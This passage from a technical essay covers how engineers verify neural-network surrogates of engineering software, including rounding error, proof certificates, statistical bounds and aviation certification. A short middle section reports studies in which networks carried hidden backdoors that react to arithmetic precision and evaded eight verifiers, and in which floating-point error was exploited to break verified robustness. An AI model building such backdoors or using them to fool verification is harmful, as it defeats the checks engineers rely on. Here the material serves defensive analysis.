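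The 3% usually comes from comparing the reference simulation with measurements, which cover only some inputs. The 8.15% total is therefore no better established than the 3%, even though the network's share is proven. The 3% also has to hold throughout D. If engineers validated the simulation only for moderate loads, a proof that the network matches it under extreme loads does not show that either is accurate there.

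Such a proof also can't detect faults in f. If the software contains a bug, an accurate surrogate reproduces it. If the manufacturer later fixes the bug, the theorem still applies only to the old version, and the engineer has to recompute the enclosures and repeat the checks wherever f has changed.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the device that runs it uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so each operation can introduce a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 in 64-bit arithmetic, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1.

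These differences can invalidate a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) adjusted the brightness of images until a complete verifier could only just prove that small changes wouldn't alter the labels that image classifiers gave them. Then they searched for small changes that did alter the labels when the networks ran in ordinary software. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which combined 64 images with five ways of running the network. They succeeded in half the cases that used a fast graphics-processor algorithm with larger rounding errors. But all the successes were near-ties, in which the correct label led by at most 0.00032 in the network's score.

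Szász and colleagues showed that the difference can be as large as an attacker wants. They gave a classifier hidden neurons that detect how the device does its arithmetic and then change the network's answers. One such network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected a backdoor that reacts to precision. Another network's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% on the same graphics processor and software when it processed images one at a time instead of in batches of ten. The verifiers detected that backdoor, but all missed a harder version that reacts to a rarer order of addition.

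A team that trains its own surrogate has little reason to worry about a hidden backdoor, and it can bound rounding errors with a standard formula. When a program adds n products in any order, the rounding error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. The ten-neuron network has only positive terms and needs about a dozen successive roundings, so its relative rounding error is less than one part in a million, which is tiny compared with a 5% tolerance. In a deeper network, the engineer carries the error through each layer, then narrows the limits by the total rounding error before running the verifier.

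Rounding matters much more for a relative tolerance when the output is small but the numbers inside the network are large. Suppose the correct output is 0.001 and the network computes it as the difference between two numbers close to 10,000. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers of that size are about 0.001 apart, so rounding one of them can change the output by half its value, which would violate a 5% tolerance even if the network's weights were perfect. A tolerance floor larger than the rounding error solves this problem.

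Rounding error on low-precision hardware can use up the tolerance even without such cancellation. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in machine-learning chips, keeps only 8 significant binary digits. Each rounding can be off by up to 0.4%, so a dozen in the same direction can add up to nearly 5%. In one common 8-bit format, a single rounding can be off by almost 6%. Proofs for such devices have to model their arithmetic.

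The reference code rounds too, so its outputs can fall slightly outside an enclosure derived from the exact formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of x/(1 + |x|), which always increases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. An engineer who takes m and M from the ends of a cell because the formula always increases should therefore widen the enclosure slightly.

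### Verifying the code itself

An alternative is to verify the program that the device will run, including its rounding. General-purpose software verifiers, which prove properties of programs written in languages such as C, can do this in principle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 problems with known or previously reported answers, allowing each tool 900 seconds of processor time per problem. The problems ranged from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

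On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the problems, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. CBMC had the most right answers, 371, but it also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC had 162 right answers and no wrong ones. PeSCo declared ten false properties proved, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

The 96 problems most similar to surrogate verification involve networks that approximate a polynomial. CBMC solved 45 of these, ESBMC solved the six simplest, and the other six tools solved none. On the full set of 912 problems, ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong. The 2026 version solved only 114 but got none wrong.

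The same researchers translated problems from the neural-network verification competition into C. For 206 of the 208 problems where a competition tool had found a counterexample, at least one counterexample still worked in the C version. This suggests that rounding rarely changes the outcome for ordinary networks, although the evidence covers counterexamples and not proofs. For now, the most practical approach seems to be to combine a real-number verifier with a separate bound on rounding error. Szász and colleagues add that a verifier's bounds are reliable for a deployed network if they follow the device's exact precision, rounding and order of operations. This is easier on a simple processor that always executes the same instructions than on a graphics processor.

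If a system rounds its inputs to a grid, engineers can more simply run the network at every grid point and compare its outputs with the original software's. Christensen and colleagues build their collision-avoidance hybrids by running the network at every grid point. If engineers repeat the comparison with the final code on the final device, they need neither a verifier nor a rounding bound, because they have observed every possible output.

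### Thresholds and feedback

A small numerical error can have a large effect on a later decision. Suppose a runway-overrun warning sounds when the estimated braking distance exceeds the 2,000 metres of runway that remain. The reference gives 2,050 metres, so the warning should sound. If the surrogate's estimate is 5% lower, at about 1,948 metres, the warning will not sound.

With a proved tolerance of 5%, the two programs can disagree about the warning only if the reference value is between about 1,905 and 2,105 metres. The engineer can also lower the threshold for the network's output to 1,900 metres, so that the warning sounds in every case where the reference exceeds 2,000. This causes some unnecessary warnings, which can start when the reference is at about 1,810 metres.

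In a feedback loop, the network's output affects its later inputs, so errors can accumulate. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego et al.) distinguishes static properties, which relate one input to one output, from properties of a whole sequence of states, such as a temperature never exceeding 60 degrees. An accuracy guarantee is a static property, so proving something about the sequence takes additional methods, such as computing every state the system could reach after a given number of steps.

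Suppose a simulation calculates each state from the previous one, and a surrogate is within 0.01 of it at every step. If L is a Lipschitz constant for one step of the simulation, then after k steps from the same starting point the two can differ by at most

0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

If L is 0.9, old errors shrink and the difference never exceeds 0.1. If L is 1, the difference can reach 0.5 after 50 steps, and if L is 1.1, it can reach 11.6. The same accuracy proof can therefore be more than enough for one system and nearly useless for another. The formula also holds only if the surrogate's states stay in D, which needs its own proof.

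### Passing the bound on as a disturbance

A proved absolute bound ε lets engineers treat the surrogate's error as an unknown disturbance of at most ε (see the section on tolerances). *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* does this for both discrete-time and continuous-time systems. Engineers can then analyse the larger system using only the network and this bound, without the original software. If the bound differs between cells, the disturbance limit can vary with the state, which gives a tighter result.

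A relative tolerance also works, but the bound on the disturbance must be computed from the network's output N(x), because f is no longer available. An error of at most 5% of |f(x)| is at most 5.26% of |N(x)|. With a tolerance floor of a, the disturbance is therefore at most max(a, 0.0526·|N(x)|).

If the network replaces a controller, its approximation error acts as a disturbance to the commands. Engineers may already have shown that the original controller keeps the system safe despite small errors in carrying out its commands. For example, their safety argument might allow the rudder angle to be wrong by up to 0.5 degrees, of which the rudder mechanism can contribute up to 0.3. The same argument then applies to the network if a proof shows that its commands stay within 0.2 degrees of the original controller's.

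This doesn't work for a choice between distinct actions, since turning left instead of right isn't a small disturbance. The whole loop then needs its own analysis. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyzed the loop with 45 networks replacing an early version of the collision-avoidance table, and found the replacement unsafe. Good average performance doesn't guarantee safety either. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a control network that did very well in tests but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely wind disturbances could make it fail. The researchers found the problem only through verification.

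### Checking the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program that can contain bugs or make rounding errors. If it returns a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network. A report that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way, so some verifiers also produce a proof certificate, which a simpler program can check.

The two-neuron network from the section on verifiers shows what a certificate contains. When its first neuron is on and its second is off, its output is 16 + s, and s is at most 0.5. An output above 16.6 would require s to be greater than 0.6. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives 0 > 0.1, which is impossible. The certificate lists each combination of on and off neurons that the verifier considered, with the multiples of the inequalities that lead to a contradiction like this one. Checking those multiples takes only arithmetic, even though finding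 them may take hours.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues present *PICID*, a verifier that writes its certificates in a standard format. An independent checker, Carcara, checks them using exact arithmetic. On a set of ACAS Xu problems, PICID proved 110 properties. Carcara confirmed 98 of the proofs in full and ran out of time or memory on 11, and the remaining proof had a gap. On another set of problems, PICID wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, but gaps in the certificate marked the steps where the error could have occurred.

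Certificates still make verification much slower. NeuralSAT, a faster verifier, proved 135 of the ACAS Xu properties, but its own checker, which uses floating-point arithmetic, confirmed only 58 of those proofs. PICID's certificates also leave out the steps that simplify the problem before the search begins. They apply to the network as a function of real numbers, so the engineer still needs a bound on the device's rounding errors.

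Without certificates, engineers can run a second verifier and compare the answers. This works well for catching programming mistakes if the two tools share little code. It is less useful when the tools share a wrong assumption, since all eight verifiers in the study by Szász and colleagues missed the same backdoors. Engineers can also test the finished device on a few million random inputs, because a single output outside the proved limits shows that something in the chain is wrong.

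## Guarantees available when the original software cannot be bounded

A domain-wide proof needs an enclosure of f in every cell, and for much engineering software nobody can supply one. The simulator may be a closed program that customers can run but not read. It may be too slow. A grid of 180 cells along each of three inputs has 5.8 million cells, which would take 665 years of processor time at an hour per run. Or the software may have a valid Lipschitz constant that is too large to use. If the output can change by 1,000 times its own value per unit of input, a 5% check needs cells narrower than 0.0001, and three inputs that each range over one unit would need about 10¹² of them. With the 216 loads of the Airbus stress networks, there would be far too many cells to check even with a perfect enclosure of f.

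Weaker guarantees are still available in these cases. They differ mainly in which inputs they cover.

| Method | What it covers | What the engineer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-wide proof | Every input | The error is within the tolerance |
| Random sampling | All but a small share of inputs, at a stated confidence | The error is within the tolerance |
| Targeted search | Only the inputs tried | The worst error is at least this large |
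| Shifted surrogate | All but a small share of inputs, at a stated confidence | The output isn't too low |
| Overestimation learning | Every input, if the software is monotone | The output isn't too low |
| Monotonicity proof | Every pair of inputs in the proved region | The output moves in the right direction |
| Bound from the equations | One output at a time | The output is this close to the exact solution |

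### What error-free random samples prove

Suppose an engineer draws n inputs independently at random, runs both programs on each, and finds every error within the tolerance. If a random input breaks the tolerance with probability p, all n inputs pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer picks a small risk δ and rules out every p for which a clean result would be less likely than δ. That leaves

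p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is about 3/n.

| Error-free samples | Failure rate at most, 95% confidence | Failure rate at most, δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.95% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.021% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.00029% | 0.0020% |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or any property of f, so sampling works as well for 216 inputs as for one. It can also catch faults that a sampled Lipschitz constant misses. The forgotten correction between x = 4.001 and x = 4.002 in the earlier example covers 1/9,000 of the range from 1 to 10, so a million random samples would land in it about 111 times.

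But p only limits how often the network's error exceeds the tolerance, not how large the error can be. It also depends on the distribution the engineer samples from, which may differ from the inputs in service. Each network has to be tested on fresh samples. An engineer who retrains the network after a failure and tests it again on the same inputs can't use the formula, because the choice of the new network depended on those inputs.

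In *Fast and Accurate Bandpass Integration of Complex SEDs with Neural Networks*, Bianchio (2026) tests a neural network that replaces a slow calculation of how much light from interstellar dust a telescope's detector collects, given nine parameters of the dust. The largest relative error on 1,048,576 test points was 0.08%, under the 0.1% that one astronomical analysis program generally accepts. Bianchio nevertheless prefers to report the 99.9th percentile of the error, because a few isolated outliers can dominate the maximum.

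This may be a sensible choice for a map of the sky. A map of 10 million pixels could then have about 10,000 with errors above the reported figure, which would hardly affect most uses of the map. But for a runway warning, the engineer most needs to know about the isolated outliers.

Bianchio chose the test points with a Sobol sequence, a deterministic pattern that spreads points evenly. This is good at finding wide regions of error, but the formula for a probability bound doesn't apply because it assumes independent random points. If a second test used the same number of independent random points and also found no error above 0.1%, it would show with 95% confidence that at most 3 inputs in a million exceed that error.

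### Searching for the worst input

A program can search for large errors instead of sampling at random. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, measured how much difference this makes. They simulated neural networks that run some layers on optical hardware. The hardware has 32 settings, such as the alignment of a lens, and each is known only to within a tolerance. They wanted to know how large the network's error can become when every setting is within its tolerance.

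For each of 120 trained networks, the researchers compared the largest error among 1,000 random combinations of settings with the largest error that several search methods could find. The error found by searching was between 1.06 and 2.71 times the largest error in the random sample, with a median of 1.63.

Random sampling found smaller errors than the search even with more samples. The search used 16,256 evaluations per network. When Roy and colleagues used the same number for random sampling on 24 of the networks, the largest error the search found was still 1.21 to 2.26 times the largest from random sampling. For four networks they drew 100,000 random combinations, and the largest error among these was only 47% to 68% of the one the search found.

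The two results are consistent. Since none of 1,000 random combinations reached the error found by the search, the probability of drawing one that does is at most 0.37% (the formula above with δ = 0.025). This does not bound the size of the rare errors. In many of the networks, the worst combination had two settings at the ends of their ranges in each of the four optical layers. A random draw puts all eight values within a tenth of their range from those ends about once in 100 million tries.

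This can change an engineering decision. Nuclear safety analysts often run a simulation 59 times and take the largest result as an upper limit on the 95th percentile, with 95% confidence, as in the first row of the table. On a heat-exchanger task, 11 networks passed this test with a 1% limit on the error in mean pressure. None of their 1,000 random combinations produced an error above 1%, but the search found a combination that did for all 11 networks.

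Roy and colleagues searched over hardware tolerances rather than the networks' inputs, so their ratios don't apply directly to surrogates on ordinary computers. They cite an earlier search over the inputs of surrogates for nuclear cooling systems, in which changing a few inputs raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%.

A search proves only that the worst error is at least as large as the largest error it finds. Roy and colleagues also tried to compute a guaranteed upper bound for two networks. When they shrank all the tolerances to 0.5% of their real size, the bound was at most 9% above the largest error found, but with the tolerances at full size it was at least 600 million times too large.

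Searching for errors is harder with a closed simulator because it provides no gradient. One alternative is to train a second surrogate independently and search for inputs where the two networks disagree. This search needs no simulator runs. For positive outputs, if one network's output is more than 1.05/0.95 (about 1.105) times the other's, at least one network must violate a 5% tolerance. The engineer then runs the simulator at that input to find out which. The search misses errors that both networks share.

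### Airbus's shifted surrogate

For braking distance, only underestimates are dangerous, and sampling can support a one-sided guarantee. Mélanie Ducoffe, Sébastien Gerchinovitz and Jayant Sen Gupta define safety this way in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (2020). A surrogate is (1 − ε)-safe if

P(N(X) ≥ f(X)) ≥ 1 − ε,

where X is a random input from a chosen distribution. Here ε is a probability of failure and not a tolerance on the error.

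An ordinary surrogate fails this badly, because training for accuracy leaves it too low about as often as too high. In the Airbus data that Ducoffe presents, two networks trained in the usual ways underestimated the braking distance 53% and 55% of the time. The remedy is to add a fixed amount t to every output:

1. Train a network on 544,000 examples.
2. Run it on 181,000 separate calibration examples and find the largest underestimate.
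3. Use that underestimate as t, so that the shifted network is never too low on the calibration examples.
4. Calculate a bound on how often the shifted network will be too low on new inputs.

In the last step, the same examples determine the shift and test it, so the researchers prove a bound that holds for all possible shifts at once, including one chosen after seeing the data. The bound is the observed share of underestimates plus a small remainder, which comes from Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed frequency can differ from the true probability.

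With δ = 10⁻⁹, the shifted surrogate underestimates with probability at most 4 in 10,000. Here δ is the chance of drawing a calibration set so unrepresentative that this bound is wrong, not the chance of a dangerous landing. On 181,000 further test examples, the observed rate of underestimation was at most 1 in 100,000.

For this shift, a simpler argument gives a better figure. The probability that more than a fraction p of future values exceed the largest of n random values is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the reasoning behind the 59 nuclear simulations, and it already accounts for the shift being chosen from the data. With 181,000 examples and δ = 10⁻⁹, it limits the failure probability to about 1.1 in 10,000. The researchers' bound also covers smaller shifts that leave a few underestimates.

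Shifting makes the predictions less accurate on average. If the worst underestimate in the calibration set is 12 metres, every prediction goes up by 12 metres, including those that were already right. Before shifting, the two ordinary networks had mean squared errors of 5.3 and 5.7. After shifting, mean squared errors ranged from 94 to 142, so the typical error grew at least fourfold. The best result, 94, came from a network trained with a penalty that includes an estimate of the later shift. Because a single bad example determines t, it is worth reducing the largest underestimate during training even if the average error rises somewhat.

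The guarantee requires no assumption about f, which may jump or oscillate, but it depends on the distribution of inputs. If an engineer samples uniformly and doubles the volume of the domain by adding conditions in which the surrogate never fails, the failure probability halves, although landings are no safer. Ducoffe notes that certification authorities want the domain to be larger than the range of real use, which could have this effect.

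### Overestimates for every input

A guarantee for every input is possible if the engineer knows that f is monotone, meaning that raising any input never lowers the output. Braking distance, for example, grows with landing speed. If raising an input lowers the output instead, the engineer can reverse that input's sign. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* builds a surrogate on this assumption, without needing a Lipschitz constant or a formula for f.

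The method covers the domain with boxes. Let y be the corner of a box where all inputs are lowest and y′ the corner where they are all highest. The engineer trains a monotone network that satisfies N(y) ≥ f(y′) for every box. Then for any x in the box,

N(x) ≥ N(y) ≥ f(y′) ≥ f(x).

The first step holds because N is monotone, and the last because f is. A network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and its neurons' functions never decrease. With non-negative weights, ReLU neurons can only produce functions that curve upwards, so the network uses a smooth S-shaped function instead.

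For x² from 1 to 10 with nine boxes of width 1, the network must return at least 4 at x = 1, which is four times the correct value, and at least 100 at x = 9, which is 23% too high. With 49 boxes whose widths grow in proportion to x, the required value at the start of each box is only about 10% above x². The proof still holds if f has jumps, which only make the surrogate too high just before them.

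The researchers tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs, using 150,000 runs on a grid:

| Network | Root-mean-square error | Test points not underestimated | Guarantee for every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary, trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotone, with the box requirement | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |

The second and third networks are about equally accurate. The only evidence for the second is a test at 75,000 random points, which bounds its failure rate at about 4 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. The third can't underestimate anywhere if f is monotone.

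Almost all the lost accuracy comes from the coarse grid. With six inputs, 150,000 runs allow only about seven values per input, and the values the network had to reach were on average 263 above the simulation's. Splitting boxes only where f changes a lot reduces this problem, but the worst-case number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A version that used a fixed set of existing data had an error of 446.

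Monotonicity has to be justified from the physics, because sampling can't establish it. A simulation may violate monotonicity slightly when its numerical error varies from run to run. If the output is always within η of a monotone function, adding 2η to each required value restores the guarantee.

If f is monotone, its values at two opposite corners of a cell are exactly the m and M of the local check, so an ordinary verifier can complete the check. The network doesn't have to be monotone. Ducoffe describes a version of this method for braking distance that uses linear bounds on the network and splits cells without running the reference model again.

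### Properties of the network alone

Engineers can also prove properties of a surrogate without running the original software. For example, if a surrogate predicts a shorter braking distance when a brake gets worse, engineers can tell that at least one of its predictions is wrong without knowing the true distances.

*Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022) uses a mixed-integer solver to analyse this property for a braking-distance network. The solver looks for two inputs where the second differs from the first only in features that should lengthen the braking distance, but the network predicts a shorter one. Some of these features are discrete, such as the state of a brake, so methods that check the sign of a gradient don't apply.

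Vidot's program divides the input space into parts and computes lower and upper bounds on the volume where monotonicity fails. The upper bound includes every part that contains a violation, while the lower bound includes only those where monotonicity fails everywhere. Dividing the parts further brings the bounds closer together. According to Ducoffe, the braking-distance analysis took less than 10 hours on a laptop.

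Urban examines a different property of the toy runway-overrun network in the first section, namely whether one of its six inputs can change the decision to land. The program divides the range of the other five inputs into parts and leaves the sixth free. If the decision is the same throughout a part, the sixth input cannot change it there. Otherwise, the program works backwards from each decision to the values of the other five inputs that could produce it, and checks whether the two sets of values overlap.

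With a coarse limit on the size of the parts, simple interval arithmetic could analyse 46.9% of the input space, and a combination of tighter methods could analyse 90.6%. With a finer limit, the combination analysed the whole space in about two seconds. The property is false. For a runway length of 1,864, raising that one input from its lowest to its highest value increases the predicted distance from about 1,656 to 1,864.2, just enough to change the decision.

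As with stability, none of these proofs bounds the approximation error, because f doesn't appear in the property being proved. For example, a surrogate for x² should increase between x = 1 and x = 10. The function x³ does, but at x = 10 it returns 1,000 instead of 100.

If N and f are both monotone, reference values can be used to bound the error. The values of N and f at the lowest and highest corners of a cell are the four numbers in Yang and Rinard's error formula, so running each program at those two corners replaces the verifier. For the ten-neuron network between 3.98 and 4.02, this gives the same 2.1% bound as before.

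### Checking one output against the equations

Many simulators solve a known equation, so an engineer can measure how far a surrogate's output is from the equation's exact solution without using the simulator. The engineer has to measure each output separately, but the method works for any input, including one far outside the training data.

As a simple example, suppose a 1-ohm resistor is in series with a parallel pair of 4 and 12 ohms. The total resistance is 4 ohms, but suppose we don't know this and have only rough guesses. We can use two old principles of physics to turn those guesses into bounds.

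- Apply 1 volt across the circuit. Any guess at the voltage between the 1-ohm resistor and the pair gives a total power at least as large as the true one. The true voltage there is 0.75. A guess of 0.7 gives 0.3²/1 + 0.7²/4 + 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.2533 watts, so the resistance is at least 1/0.2533, or about 3.95 ohms.
- Send 1 ampere through the circuit. Any guess at how it divides also gives at least the true power, provided that no current appears or disappears. The true split is 0.75 to 0.25. A guess of 0.7 to 0.3 gives 1 + 4 × 0.7² + 12 × 0.3² = 4.04 watts, so the resistance is at most 4.04 ohms.

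The bounds can be computed without solving the circuit. Although the guesses were off by 0.05, the bounds are within about 1.3% of the answer, because their error depends on the square of the error in the guesses.

Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, does the same for a partial differential equation, which describes a quantity that varies through space. The problem is to find the electrical impedance of a small metal electrode against heart tissue. A solver or surrogate supplies a voltage and a current at every point. An independent program checks that the voltage has the required values on the electrode and the ground, and that the current conserves charge exactly. It then computes an interval that is guaranteed to contain the impedance, even after rounding errors.

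The target for surrogates was an interval no wider than 1%. Networks that combine a few precomputed solutions met it for inputs within the training range, with intervals at most 0.0021% wide. Outside that range, the intervals widened to between 0.3% and 25% but still contained the right answer. Dovelos compared them with conformal intervals, which are set statistically from held-out examples and should contain 90% of new answers. Outside the training range, the conformal intervals missed the right answer in all 14 tests.

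A Fourier neural operator, a network that predicts a whole field at once, was harder to certify. On a grid with cells as thin as one nanometre, the intervals were too wide to be useful because the bound depends on the electric field. An error of a thousandth of a volt between points a nanometre apart produces an error in the field of a million volts per metre. Dovelos changed the mesh, enlarged the network and trained it to reduce errors in energy. The intervals were then 0.57% to 0.84% wide in all 12 tests inside the training range.

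The interval contains the exact solution, so it can expose faults in the reference software too. Dovelos put five plausible one-line bugs into a correct solver. All five versions passed the usual test of refining the grid and checking whether the answer converges. The checker detected all five, including one whose answer was only about 0.2% off.

A device could check every output in service and replace any whose interval is wider than 1% with the original solver's answer. Every answer it used would then have a guarantee. However, Dovelos's faster checker takes 4% to 15% of the time that the solver takes to compute both fields, so a surrogate that checks every answer can be at most about 7 to 25 times as fast as the solver. The surrogate must also return the whole voltage and current, because the checker cannot work from the impedance alone.

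### Which equations allow this

Dovelos's test problem is linear and steady, and many engineering equations are neither. With a nonlinear equation, a small residual (the amount by which an output fails to satisfy the equation) doesn't always mean a small error. For example, the equation u³ − 3u = 2.001 has one real solution, close to 2. At u = −1 the left side is 2, so the residual is 0.001, but the error is about 3.

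This can't happen if the left side always rises at a rate between two known positive limits. The slope of 2u + sin u is always between 1 and 3. For the equation 2u + sin u = 1, a guess of 0.3 leaves a residual of about 0.104, so the error must be between 0.035 and 0.104. The actual error is about 0.035.

Cortés Castillo, Dahmen and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Global Error Estimators for Parametric Monotone Nonlinearities and Neural Approximations*, extend this idea to partial differential equations. They construct a computable quantity 𝓛 for which

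c·‖u − w‖² ≤ 𝓛(w) ≤ C·‖u − w‖²,

where u is the exact solution, w is any candidate, and ‖u − w‖ measures the error over the whole field. The constants c and C are explicit. The construction introduces the flux, such as the flow of heat, as a second unknown. This puts all the nonlinearity into the rule that relates the flux to the solution, and leaves linear equations for everything else. The quantity 𝓛 then combines the residuals of the two parts.

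Earlier bounds for nonlinear problems typically held only for candidates close to the solution, so they cannot be relied on when a network may be badly wrong. The new bound holds for every candidate, and it can also serve as the penalty during training. One version applies to any network that returns both the solution and the flux in a suitably smooth form. The other requires a finite-element function, which is a field built from simple pieces on a mesh.

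The uncertainty in the error estimate depends on the ratio of C to c. If C is nine times c, the largest possible error is three times the smallest. The bound applies to the field as a whole, so a small bound doesn't rule out a large error at one point, such as the edge of a hole where a part is most likely to crack.

The theory requires a monotone nonlinearity. Cortés Castillo and colleagues develop it for diffusion, which includes heat flow through a material whose conductivity depends on the temperature gradient. For elastic stress, Dovelos cites a network that returns matching displacement and stress fields, which together give an upper bound on the network's error. The Airbus stress surrogates return only 81 numbers, so they would have to be redesigned to use such a bound. A collision-avoidance table has no governing equation to check against, and a braking-distance program with many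 rules for brakes and runway conditions may not have one either.

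## How aviation regulators use such evidence

Before new software can be used on an aircraft, the software's developer has to convince a regulator that it does what its requirements state and nothing else. A surrogate's output is unintended if it is too far from the reference function's output, so a proof that the error stays within the allowed limit over the operational domain rules out unintended outputs there.

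The evidence a regulator expects depends on how much harm a failure could do. In aviation, each function has an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level D is for functions whose failure would have minor effects.

### Why code coverage says little about a network

Developers of conventional avionics write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run. A line that never runs suggests a missing requirement or an unintended function. Under the software standard DO-178C, tests at level C must run every statement, and tests at level B must also produce both outcomes of every decision.

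A neural network passes such measures too easily. Its code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Suppose the program for the nine-neuron x² network computes every neuron with the same if-statement. At x = 5, four neurons are on and five are off, so one test runs every line and produces both outcomes of the if-statement. The output is exactly right at 25, but the network is 12.5% off at x = 4/3. A stricter rule requiring tests to switch each neuron both on and off wouldn't help much, because two tests, at x = 1 and x = 10, would satisfy it, and the network is exact at both.

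Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, adds that nobody can trace a network's weights or individual lines of code back to particular requirements. Cofer, who works at the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, suggests making up for this missing traceability with formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. This may be feasible for networks that have a few bounded numerical inputs and are used only to save memory or computing time. Cofer's examples include fuel measurement and ACAS Xu.

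### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level network

Collins chose a modest level D function, Recommended Cruise Level, for its first attempt at approval. The function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. It uses a compact neural network to replace an algorithm that needs much more computation.

*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on a panel where Kyle Ford of Collins described the project. The network offered no new capability, since Collins mainly wanted to test the route to certification. The company worked on the project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for more than a year.

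According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins began with a white paper that contained:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

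The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which is a way of showing that a product meets the regulations. They recorded it in issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for equipment. The FAA uses issue papers to settle how applicants can show compliance when a technology doesn't fit the existing guidance. An issue paper specifies what an applicant has to show, but the applicant still has to show it for each product. The network was only one component of a larger system, but the FAA didn't relax its demands for that reason.

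The published accounts don't establish that the cruise-level network is the one Collins verified with its adaptive splitting method in 2025. Clavière calls the verified network only "a neural network–based avionics function". The cruise-level network might well fit the method, which needs few inputs and a bounded domain, but so might a fuel gauge, which Cofer lists as a separate application. Cofer is an author of both the verification paper and the account of the cruise-level approval, and that account describes test results but doesn't mention a formal proof.

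The approval is therefore a precedent for putting a surrogate on an aircraft, but not for using an error proof to get one approved. Level D didn't really require such a proof. Cofer describes software at that level as a "black box", which developers test against its requirements without having to show much about its implementation or anything about unintended functions. DO-178C doesn't require code coverage at level D either, so the problem that an error proof would solve didn't arise in the cruise-level case.

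### Europe's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance and published its latest concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance centres on "learning assurance", planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished network must meet its requirements, be robust, and generalise well enough to inputs outside its training data.

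The concept papers turn this into numbered objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe LM-02 and LM-05 as requiring applicants to choose performance measures and check the network against them on independent data. Under LM-06, applicants show that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade its behaviour. Similarly, an error proof for the network that the verifier analysed must be shown to hold for the one on the device.

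Objective LM-04 is the most relevant to an error proof, because applicants must provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on the data its developers used. The classical bounds are statistical. Suppose b bits store a network's parameters and its developers train it on n independent random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its failure rate on new inputs from the same source exceeds its failure rate on the training data by at most

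√((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The bound includes a term in b because training picks one of 2ᵇ possible networks, and the bound has to hold for whichever it picks. For a 2.4 MB network, like the first replacement for the ACAS Xu table, b is about 19 million. With 120 million examples, one for every point in that table, the network could still fail 24 percentage points more often than it did in training. Reducing this to 1 point would take about 67 billion examples.

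Fresh test data give a much smaller margin. The network doesn't depend on them, so the term in b disappears, and a million examples with δ = 10⁻⁹ give a margin of about 0.3 percentage points. As with all random sampling, the result holds only for the distribution from which the examples were drawn.

A proof that bounds the error at every input also gives a generalisation bound. If the relative error is at most 5% everywhere in the domain, the average relative error is at most 5% for any distribution of inputs within it, with no failure probability δ. Clavière presents the Collins method this way, as an alternative to statistical bounds that come with a confidence level. I find this the most convincing answer to LM-04 for surrogates with few inputs, although a worst-case bound can be far above the average error.

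EASA has also paid for research into the statistical methods. *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, May 2024), which summarises a two-year project, reviews the available generalisation bounds and warns that engineers often misunderstand them. Some bounds depend on a measure of the size of the network's weights, and for some of those measures, networks with better scores generalise worse. One of the project's three test cases was a set of networks that replace the ACAS Xu tables.

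For now EASA accepts only networks that learn from labelled examples before they go into service, and only at level C or below. Developers can't lower the level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system. Until there are permanent rules, EASA handles applications case by case, with special conditions based on the concept papers.

### What ForMuLA proposed

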